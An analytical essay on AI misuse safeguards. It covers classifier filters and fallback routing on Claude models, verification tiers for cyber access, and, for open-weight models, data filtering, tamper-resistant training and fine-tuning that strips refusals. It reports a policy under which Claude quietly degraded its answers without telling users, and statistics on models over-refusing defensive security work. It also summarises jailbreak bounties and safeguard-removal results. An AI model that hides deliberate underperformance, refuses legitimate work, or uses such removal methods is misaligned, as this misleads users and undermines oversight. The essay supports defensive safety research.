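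On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. A 1% rate would be far too high for a filter that refuses requests, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of the whole probe-based system. But Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* points out that self-assessment only marks conversations for later review, so a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. A million harmless conversations would still produce 10,000 false flags that take up reviewers' time, which is why each assessment includes a priority score. Like other self-checks, the method relies on the model under attack, so it is a poor substitute for a separate filter.

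### Who could copy this

Control of the servers matters most, because the probe needs the main model's activations. A company that rents its model can still put a small classifier in front of a larger classifier, but both then have to process text that the main model has already processed.

A company that runs an open-weight model has access to its activations and can train a linear probe on them with little computing. The harder part is writing the rules, generating the examples, choosing thresholds on real traffic and paying people to attack the result. Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first bounty programme and $55,000 after the public demonstration, and staff time surely cost far more. If the whole programme cost $2 million a year, a company would spend 0.02 cents per request if it served ten billion requests a year, but $2 per request if it served a million, which is probably more than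 the answers themselves cost.

High traffic also reduces the relative memory overhead, which the cost formula leaves out. The second classifier has to stay loaded even if it processes only 5% of the traffic. A large provider can share one copy among many copies of the main model, which keeps it in use. A firm with a single copy of an 8-billion-parameter model would need twice the memory to add a classifier of the same size, and that classifier would sit idle most of the day. It might do better to use the probe alone and accept more false alarms.

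The last condition is that the filter covers only a short list of severe harms. A few hundred refusals per million requests are easy to justify when one missed attack could contribute to mass deaths. They are harder to justify for insults or bad legal advice. A provider that covered twenty subjects with similar filters, each refusing a different 0.05% of requests, would refuse 1% of its traffic. The boundaries of most of those subjects would also be harder to write down than a list of controlled chemicals.

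## One model with two levels of safeguards for different users

A chemical-weapons filter inconveniences few people, because few people need to make controlled chemicals. Filtering cybersecurity requests is harder, since defenders and attackers often ask for the same things. Someone checking whether a flaw in a hospital's software is dangerous may need the same code as someone planning to exploit it, and a filter cannot distinguish them by the code alone.

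In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 is open to all customers and has filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity filters. It went first to approved members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that protect critical software.

Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* reports Anthropic's own measurements of the gap. Mythos 5 succeeded 88.4% of the time on a test of finding vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and 83.8% on CyberGym, another cyber test. Fable 5 scored zero on both. But Anthropic ran these tests without trying to evade the filters, so they don't measure resistance to jailbreaks. It also set Fable 5 to block flagged requests, whereas an ordinary user would have received an answer from a weaker model.

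The jailbreak tests were also encouraging, though less conclusive. An outside bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists four kinds of request that the filters should catch:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as writing exploits or malware
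- much of the biology that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology, toxicology and drug design
- distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model
- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips

When a filter flags a request, the service runs it again on a weaker Claude model in the same conversation. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. At launch the weaker model was always Claude Opus 4.8. Biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cyber requests still go to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 also has its own cyber filters, and Anthropic says it may pass requests such as exploit generation and penetration testing (authorised attacks to find weaknesses) to Opus 4.8.

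The filters check everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memories. The text of a security article can therefore trigger a switch when a user asks for a summary of it.

Under the original policy for the filter on building language models, Claude would make itself less effective on such requests without telling the user. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, drew attention to this policy in the system card (Anthropic's published safety report on the model). After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong trade-off, and it made the switch visible. It also warned that false alarms might increase while it refined the filters. A hidden limit gives an attacker less feedback to learn from, but an innocent user may spend hours on poor answers without knowing that another model would do better.

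### Why a weaker answer costs less than a refusal

Let b be the share of harmless requests that a filter wrongly flags, and v the value of the weaker model's answer as a fraction of the stronger model's. Then

average loss of usefulness = b × (1 − v)

A refusal that contains nothing useful has v = 0. Suppose a provider will give up 0.5% of its model's usefulness. It can wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless requests if it refuses flagged requests, or 5% if it passes them to a model whose answers are worth 90% as much. A provider that uses a fallback model can therefore choose a much stricter operating point within the same safety budget.

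The real value of v depends on the request. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 with fallback scored 64.9 on Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability, only 3.5% above Opus 4.8. On that measure, a wrongly rerouted user loses little, but Fable 5 is far more capable in the subjects where users are rerouted, which is why the filters exist. Someone who asks about a blood test may not notice the change, while a drug designer may find the weaker model's answer useless.

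The same article reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The model still ranked at or near the top of benchmarks when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, but dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures. A company comparing models should check which method a published score uses.

Fallback also gives the attacker the weaker model's answer, so it is safe only if that model adds little to what attackers can already do or has adequate safeguards of its own. A provider whose second-best model is nearly as dangerous as its best would gain little from this design.

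In practice, the loss can exceed the formula's estimate. After a switch, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back, so one false alarm can affect an afternoon's work. Changing back may not help, because the flagged text remains in the conversation and can trigger the filter again.

Developers who use Fable 5 through Anthropic's API don't get fallback by default. Until they set it up, a blocked request returns a normal success code and a stop reason, so a program that checks only for error codes could treat the response as a finished answer.

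Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation or language-model development filters block before any answer appears, which makes repeated attacks more expensive. It chose these categories because they had the lowest false-alarm rates as of September 2026. It does not charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage, presumably because too many customers would be charged for requests blocked by mistake.

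### How much ordinary work the filters catch

At launch, Anthropic said the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This can't be compared with the 0.05% refusal rate of its chemical and biological filters on earlier models, because that rate is a share of traffic, not sessions. If a session had 20 independent requests, a 5% chance of triggering the filters at least once would mean that they flagged about 0.26% of requests.

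The average hides large differences between users, as it did for chemistry questions under Anthropic's earlier filters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that security professionals account for 2% of sessions and are switched to Opus 4.8 in 60% of them, while everyone else is switched in 3.5%. The average is then 4.6%, which fits the published figure even though the model is nearly unusable for the professionals. Box makes the same point about security teams. It cites a researcher at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who reported that Fable 5 handed incident response, basic forensics and the writing of attack-detection rules to Opus 4.8, although all of these are ordinary defensive work.

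Scale AI's *Defensive Refusal Bias* study (2026) measured how often language models refuse defensive work, using 2,390 real requests from a cyber defence competition. Models refused 12.2% of all the requests and 43.8% of those about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before anyone attacks. These refusals came from the models themselves, so the figures don't show how often Fable 5's filters wrongly block defensive requests.

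Many of Fable 5's false alarms are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though they are probably harmless. Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 100, and every truly dangerous request scores at least 70. If the filter blocks everything above 40, it still catches any dangerous request whose disguise lowers its score by 20 points. But it also blocks harmless requests that score between 40 and 70. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

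Anthropic then tightened the cyber filter further, though measured danger had little to do with the decision. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

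According to Anthropic, the technique exposed no special ability, because Opus 4.8 and other weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If so, the new classifier made Fable 5 worse for programmers while making attacks barely any harder. The classifier may well have been necessary to get the controls lifted, but that is a political benefit. Redwood Research warned that developers under outside pressure may spend their safety budget on satisfying outsiders, and the warning seems to apply here.

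Later changes went the other way:

| Date (2026) | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| July | New cyber classifier after the Amazon report | More false alarms in routine coding |
| August | Narrower biology filter | About 85% fewer biology switches |
| September | Looser cyber filter in Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users |

Anthropic began with a filter that blocked almost all biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), building a precise filter would have taken weeks or months longer and delayed the model for everyone, including people who never ask about biology. Starting with the broad filter was sensible for a general product, but it gave biologists little reason to use the model. Even after the August change, Fable 5 was not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

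ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the September figure as a 60% reduction in false positives. But iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes it as 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and adds that Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities in defensive work. The old filter blocked such requests on purpose, so part of the fall comes from a change in the rules, not better recognition of harmless requests.

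The earlier, stricter safeguards probably lost Anthropic some business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

### Checking the user instead of the prompt

A user's claim of authorisation is almost worthless as evidence, because a thief can type "I am authorised to test this system" as easily as a penetration tester can. In the Scale study, models refused more often when users stated their authorisation. Anthropic reports the opposite weakness in Mythos 5.1, which accepts claims of authorisation that it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Neither response is reliable. A trust tier replaces the claim with a check that the provider makes before the conversation starts.

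Let P be the probability that a request comes from an attacker, H the harm if the model helps the attacker, and B the benefit lost if the provider blocks a legitimate user. Blocking is worthwhile when

P × H > (1 − P) × B

If the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, the provider should block whenever P is above about 0.1%. Suppose attackers send one in 100 of the public's requests for exploit code, but only one in 10,000 of those from vetted security teams. The provider should then block the public and serve the vetted teams, even when their requests are worded identically. A better filter could not tell these requests apart, because they differ only in who is asking.

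Anthropic's scheme for doing this is the Cyber Verification Program. In July 2026 it had a single level and covered only the less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. In October it gained three tiers and access to Mythos. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
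| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | 25 | None |

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or mass data destruction, and the biology filters stay in place in every tier. Anthropic has a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists, so approval for one subject doesn't give access to the other. This limits the damage from a mistaken approval.

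OpenAI also divided access when it released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and vetted users get wider access. By the formula for loss of usefulness, a false alarm does more harm when the model refuses than when a weaker model answers instead. A user can send the refused request to an older model by hand, but an automated agent may stop. Vetting therefore matters more to a cyber defender whose requests would otherwise be refused than to one who would otherwise get a slightly worse answer.

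### What vetting costs defenders

The two-day target for Defense Access, though short for a purchasing decision, is far too long for a company that discovers an intruder on a Friday night, so security teams have to apply before they need the access. They should also not count on a fixed waiting time. The target was two business days in July and seven for every tier in an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, before the company set separate targets.

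Individuals must show a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number, and the higher tiers require further proof. A penetration-testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar credential needs all of the following for Red Team Access:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
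- at least two testers with offensive security certificates
- a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past year

A skilled tester who works alone cannot meet these terms, while large consultancies can meet them with documents they already have. The lone tester can get Defense Access as an individual, but it covers only their own systems and independent bug hunting, and client work needs further approval. At launch, when Mythos 5 was open only to selected partners, Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* concluded that the gap between rich and poor security teams had just widened. The later tiers narrow that gap for defensive work but leave much of it for offensive testing.

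Some organisations may be ineligible even if their paperwork is good. Anthropic considers the laws of the country where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews Specialized Access jointly with the US government, which might make an electricity company outside the US uncomfortable. Anthropic also said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to wrongly decline some eligible applicants.

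Data retention affects even people who never apply. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. It promises not to train models on this data and to log every time an employee views it. Anthropic has a sound reason for keeping the data, since it can't detect an attack spread over many harmless-looking requests without a record of them. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation of Fable 5 because the retained data would have included its secret questions. Hospitals and law firms may have similar objections. Anthropic plans to let eligible companies hold the data in cloud storage they control, and some organisations already have exemptions.

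Identity checks could also help users. In June, Anthropic had to cut off everyone because it couldn't tell who was American. With verified accounts, it might have kept serving the people the order didn't cover. A company that depends on one model should still keep an alternative ready, as the SANS Institute concluded from the suspension, because a government could now switch off a company's most capable model overnight.

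### Stolen accounts and other ways round

A trust tier makes approved accounts more valuable to steal. If each user has an independent 0.5% chance per year of losing control of an account, the yearly chance that an organisation loses at least one is 12% with the 25 users allowed under Specialized Access, 31% with the 75 allowed under Red Team Access, and 92% for a company that gives Defense Access to 500 people. The 0.5% is invented, but the risk rises with the number of users, so the strictest user limits belong with the most dangerous permissions. Anthropic's cheaper Team plan is weak in this respect because Defense Access applies to every user and an administrator can't restrict it to the security staff.

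Anthropic therefore restricts how approved users log in. The two higher tiers require multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key, and don't allow API keys, the passwords that programs use. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts ordinary multi-factor authentication and API keys that expire within seven days. A seven-day key stolen at a random moment works for another three and a half days on average, long enough for an automated attack. After that date, Defense Access also requires phishing-resistant logins and no longer accepts such keys. The stricter rules are probably worth the inconvenience, because a thief with an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak for anything the tier permits.

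Attackers can also use other models. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026) reports that a company in Prague reproduced Anthropic's few verifiable cyber results with a much smaller and cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness, the software that gives a model tools and directs its work. The more attackers can do the same, the less harm filters on Fable 5 prevent, while defenders still lose time to false alarms. This weakens the case for strict filters but doesn't remove it, because many would-be attackers lack the skill to build such a harness, and Anthropic's unverified results may be harder to reproduce.

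A developer can also give people the model's results without letting them direct it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model directly. Since August 2026, companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. They receive a list of vulnerabilities with severity ratings and suggested fixes, but they cannot ask Mythos 5 to write an exploit. Outside security firms are building Mythos 5 into their own products in the same way.

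This product suits a company with no security specialists better than vetting does, because such a company needs repairs rather than exploit code. It is no use to a penetration tester, who has to show that an attack works. It also carries some risk, because an attacker could use its reports to find flaws. Anthropic intends the product for code that the customer owns, but much commercial software contains open-source components that thousands of other companies also run. A dishonest customer could scan those components and attack anyone who had not yet fixed them.

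## Choosing mitigations for models whose weights are released

Anthropic can reroute a request or suspend a stolen account because people reach its models through a service it controls. A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up that control. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who downloads the model can leave out the filters, which are separate programs, and write the system prompt themselves. The developer has no accounts to ban and usually can't see what people do with the model.

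The developer also cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. People were later downloading that model over 3 million times a month.

Refusal training is part of the weights, so it comes with the download. But further training can undo it and leave the model's abilities largely intact. A company can even undo it by accident when it trains the model on its own harmless data. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, five of them with special defences. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised a harmfulness score above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the model kept at least 90% of its exam score.

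### What the safety budget can still buy

A hosted service's filters protect every request, and the service pays for them each time they run. A developer who releases weights can publish the same filters, but they protect only the services that choose to run them. The developer has to spend the rest of its safety budget before release, on changes to the model that still work after someone modifies it.

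The measure of safety changes too. An ASR describes the model as released, and an attacker may use a different version. Let H be a model's dangerous ability in some subject, d the safeguard and B the attacker's budget. The developer then wants a low value of

R(d, B) = the highest H that any modification costing at most B can produce

with the usual limit on utility loss. These invented scores show why the choice of B matters:

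| Invented safeguard | H as released | H after $1,000 of tampering | H after $1 million of tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 70 |
| Refusal training | 5 | 58 | 70 |
| No dangerous text in the training data | 20 | 22 | 55 |

A tester who only sends prompts would pick refusal training, which does almost nothing against an attacker with $1,000. It is still worth having for the many users who never modify a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call the difference between the intact and the stripped model the safety gap, and cite evidence that it widens as models get larger. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that publishes open-weight models.)

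### Leaving dangerous text out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model that has never read about a dangerous subject is harder to retrain for it. They used a proxy, biology that is related to weapons but harmless enough to study openly. Their filter had two stages:

1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the sensitive subjects. A program then searched the training data and approved every document with fewer than two of these terms. About 92% passed.
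2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which documents to exclude.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computing as training the model. Running it on everything would have taken up to about 10%, so the first stage saves computing here, as it does in a filter on live traffic.

For the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.4% of the collection, and probably more of the removed text was harmless than harmful. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters for the same number of tokens, one on the whole collection and the others on the filtered text.

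The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge outside biology, common sense and reading comprehension. On the test of sensitive biology, they scored no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice version of that test, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the items that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining items, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered one, as intended, but circuit breakers suppressed the knowledge slightly better.

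Filtering the training data protected models against retraining much better than circuit breakers did. The filtered models withstood 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as the other defences withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid the circuit breakers but had no effect on the filtered models.

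Each of these ten-thousand-step attacks took only about 17 hours on two graphics cards, which almost anyone can rent. Good training text is harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material should be harder to collect. Filtering may therefore stop amateurs and delay small groups, but a well-funded team of biologists could probably get past it.

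The protection largely disappears when the prompt contains the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about research papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

How much this matters is unclear. O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right paper could read it without the model's help. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts search better than novices, so a model that knows the subject may also search better. To their knowledge, nobody has tested this on large models. If they are right, filtering would still protect against novices who don't know what to look for.

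Filtering also works only for some harms. It seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for habits such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. For hacking, nobody yet knows whether a filter could remove knowledge that helps attackers without also removing what defenders need.

OpenAI had less encouraging results when it roughly halved several biology-related datasets for gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and had no such reduction. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the filtering had no substantial effect. A likely reason is that half of a large biology collection still covers most of the subject. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison was not a controlled test.

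A more precise filter might remove less harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) performed only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the factor was about 30. Knowledge of biology fell slightly, and other subjects were unaffected.

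Their retraining results are more modest. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after token filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to scramble knowledge the model already has. After document filtering it took only 1.5 times as many as after unlearning, far below the tenfold advantage in *Deep Ignorance*, though the subject, the models and the defence used for comparison all differed. Document filtering also made it harder to train the model to refuse only medical requests. It refused ordinary requests almost as often, so a developer should check for over-refusal after filtering.

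### Training a model to resist retraining

Filtering has to happen before the main training run, which is the most expensive part of building a model. Tamper-resistant training works on a finished model and would be much cheaper if it worked. The best-known method, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, a program repeatedly simulates an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusts the original weights so that the attack achieves less. With θ for the weights, the training minimises

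average over simulated attacks of S(θ after the attack) + λ × U(θ)

where S measures how far the safeguard has failed, U measures errors on ordinary tasks and λ sets the balance between them.

The paper that introduced TAR called it the first method to stay robust under the paper's own tests. In much harsher independent tests, Hossain and colleagues attacked the published TAR model and one trained with CRL, an extension of circuit breakers, searching for the most effective settings for each attack.

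| Version of Llama-3-8B | MMLU-Pro accuracy before tampering | Highest harmfulness score after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| With CRL | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| With TAR | 0.18 | 0.76 |

TAR cut the model's accuracy by more than half for a small gain in safety. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, and about 8 points came from answers in the wrong format. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the other two.

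This pattern is common. According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but outside testers have broken even the best within several hundred steps. The 10,000-step figure in *Deep Ignorance* also comes from the team that built the filter, so it deserves some of the same suspicion until outsiders test it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) still describes TAR as promising, though early-stage. Given TAR's effect on accuracy, a developer would be unwise to ship it in its present form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world effectiveness of all these safeguards as a key gap in the evidence.

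### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

No safeguard is reliable after release, so a developer needs to know what the model could do without any. Before releasing gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing. They trained one version to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology (with web browsing) and in cybersecurity.

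OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI asked when deciding whether to release the models. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model to OpenAI's "High" level of risk, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both.

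On the first question, the retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology tests, and o3 was below the High level. In cybersecurity it was no better than o3, and neither could complete a simulated network attack without hints. On the second question, it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing on outside biology tests. Wallace and colleagues had not given the rival models the same hostile training, so the true gap was probably smaller.

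These results supported the release, but if developers judge models only by added risk, small increases can accumulate. If five new open models each add 4 points and every developer considers that small, the total increase is 20 points. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

The choice of comparison matters just as much. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter checks for open models well below the closed frontier. But the most capable closed models have filters and account bans, so an attacker gains a lot from a weaker model that has neither. An open model could be a year behind Mythos 5 and still be the first that anyone can misuse freely for some serious purpose. They also set absolute limits, which should catch such a model if the developer tests it properly.

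The gpt-oss result is also too old to offer reassurance about newer models. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and chemistry in July 2025. Casper and colleagues estimate that open models lag closed ones by 6 to 12 months, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at about a year. If biology follows the general trend, open models would have reached a similar level by about mid-2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case testing of open models but says it remains unclear how to do this rigorously.

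### Who can do what, and who pays

| Party | Safeguards it can use | What it pays for | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Data filtering, worst-case tests, staged release | Extra training work, lost knowledge, delay | Modification after release |
| Company hosting the released model | Filters, system prompts, account bans | Memory, delay and over-refusal on its own service | Use of the same model elsewhere |
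| Provider that sells fine-tuning but keeps the weights | Checks on training data, repairs and tests after training, filters, account bans | Checking every customer's data and model | Some disguised training data |

The developer has the most influence, but its mistakes are the hardest to correct. It may not discover a faulty data filter until the end of a long training run, and fixing the filter can mean starting again. Filtering also removes knowledge for all users, including biologists who had good uses for it.

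**A host** can add the same open guard models to a downloaded model as to any other, and choose an operating point that suits its customers. It can also filter what a search tool returns, which would cover part of the gap in *Deep Ignorance*. These measures protect the host's own service and reputation, but an attacker can move to a less careful host or run a small model at home. The largest open models need expensive hardware and skilled staff, so careful hosts keep more attackers away from those.

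**A provider that sells fine-tuning** lets customers train a model that stays on the provider's servers. Hossain and colleagues describe defences that only such a provider can enforce, such as mixing safety examples into the customer's training data or repairing the model afterwards. The provider can also keep its filters in place. A text filter is probably safer than a probe, because a customer's training changes the activations that the probe depends on.

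The main weakness is the training data that customers supply. Researchers have used fine-tuning services to break the safeguards of hosted models, sometimes with examples that looked innocent to the provider's checks. Honest customers can also weaken refusals unintentionally, so a provider has to test the finished models as well as the data. With 1,000 customer models and 500 test prompts for each, it has to generate and judge 500,000 answers, and test again whenever a customer retrains.

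Some defences that fail on released weights may still be useful to this provider. Hossain and colleagues tested a weaker attack with fewer steps and mostly harmless data, which is roughly what might slip past a data check. Booster, a method that makes a model learn less from harmful examples, was nearly useless against the full attack. After the weaker attack, it cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B.

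A provider that keeps the weights can even benefit from the main weakness of data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge, then connecting it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. Vetted biologists would get useful answers, while anyone else who jailbroke the model could extract much less.

### Whether to accept the remaining risk

Much safety research depends on open weights. Park and colleagues needed them to trace attention heads, and Hossain and colleagues needed them to retest TAR. Open weights also help with privacy, since a hospital can run a model on its own machines and send no patient data to a provider that keeps it for 30 days. They help competition by letting small firms build products without renting a model from a larger rival. A company with its own copy of an open model would have kept access to it in June 2026,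 when Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 for everyone.

These are strong reasons to release most models, but weaker reasons to release the most dangerous abilities of the strongest ones. A hospital that wants summaries of patient notes doesn't need expert help with virology, so a model with that knowledge filtered out would serve it about as well. Safety researchers are the hardest case, because some need to study the dangerous version, but a developer can give them supervised access.

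The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't undo it, whereas a closed model can still be released later. Better tools may also make the same weights more dangerous next year. Not every attacker needs skill, because, as Tse and colleagues point out, one expert team can strip a model's safeguards and republish it for everyone else. Casper and colleagues report that there are already thousands of open text models with their safeguards deliberately disabled, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

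Because release is permanent, waiting has a value of its own. Suppose that waiting t months has a probability q of revealing a danger serious enough to cancel the release. Let L be the harm this would avoid and b the benefit lost per month. Waiting is worthwhile when

q × L > t × b

Suppose delaying a release by three months costs $10 million a month and has a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of harm. Waiting then saves $100 million on average and costs $30 million, so the developer should wait. But if an equally capable open model already exists, most of that harm could happen anyway. If the release would add only $500 million of harm, waiting saves $5 million on average, which is less than it costs, and the developer should release the model.

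A developer can recover some of the lost benefit by releasing in stages. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI released its model GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group through a hosted service, and finally to the public as weights. If the partners or early users find a serious problem, the developer can still add filters, retrain the model or cancel the public release. Once the weights are public, it can only warn people and ask hosts to take down their copies.
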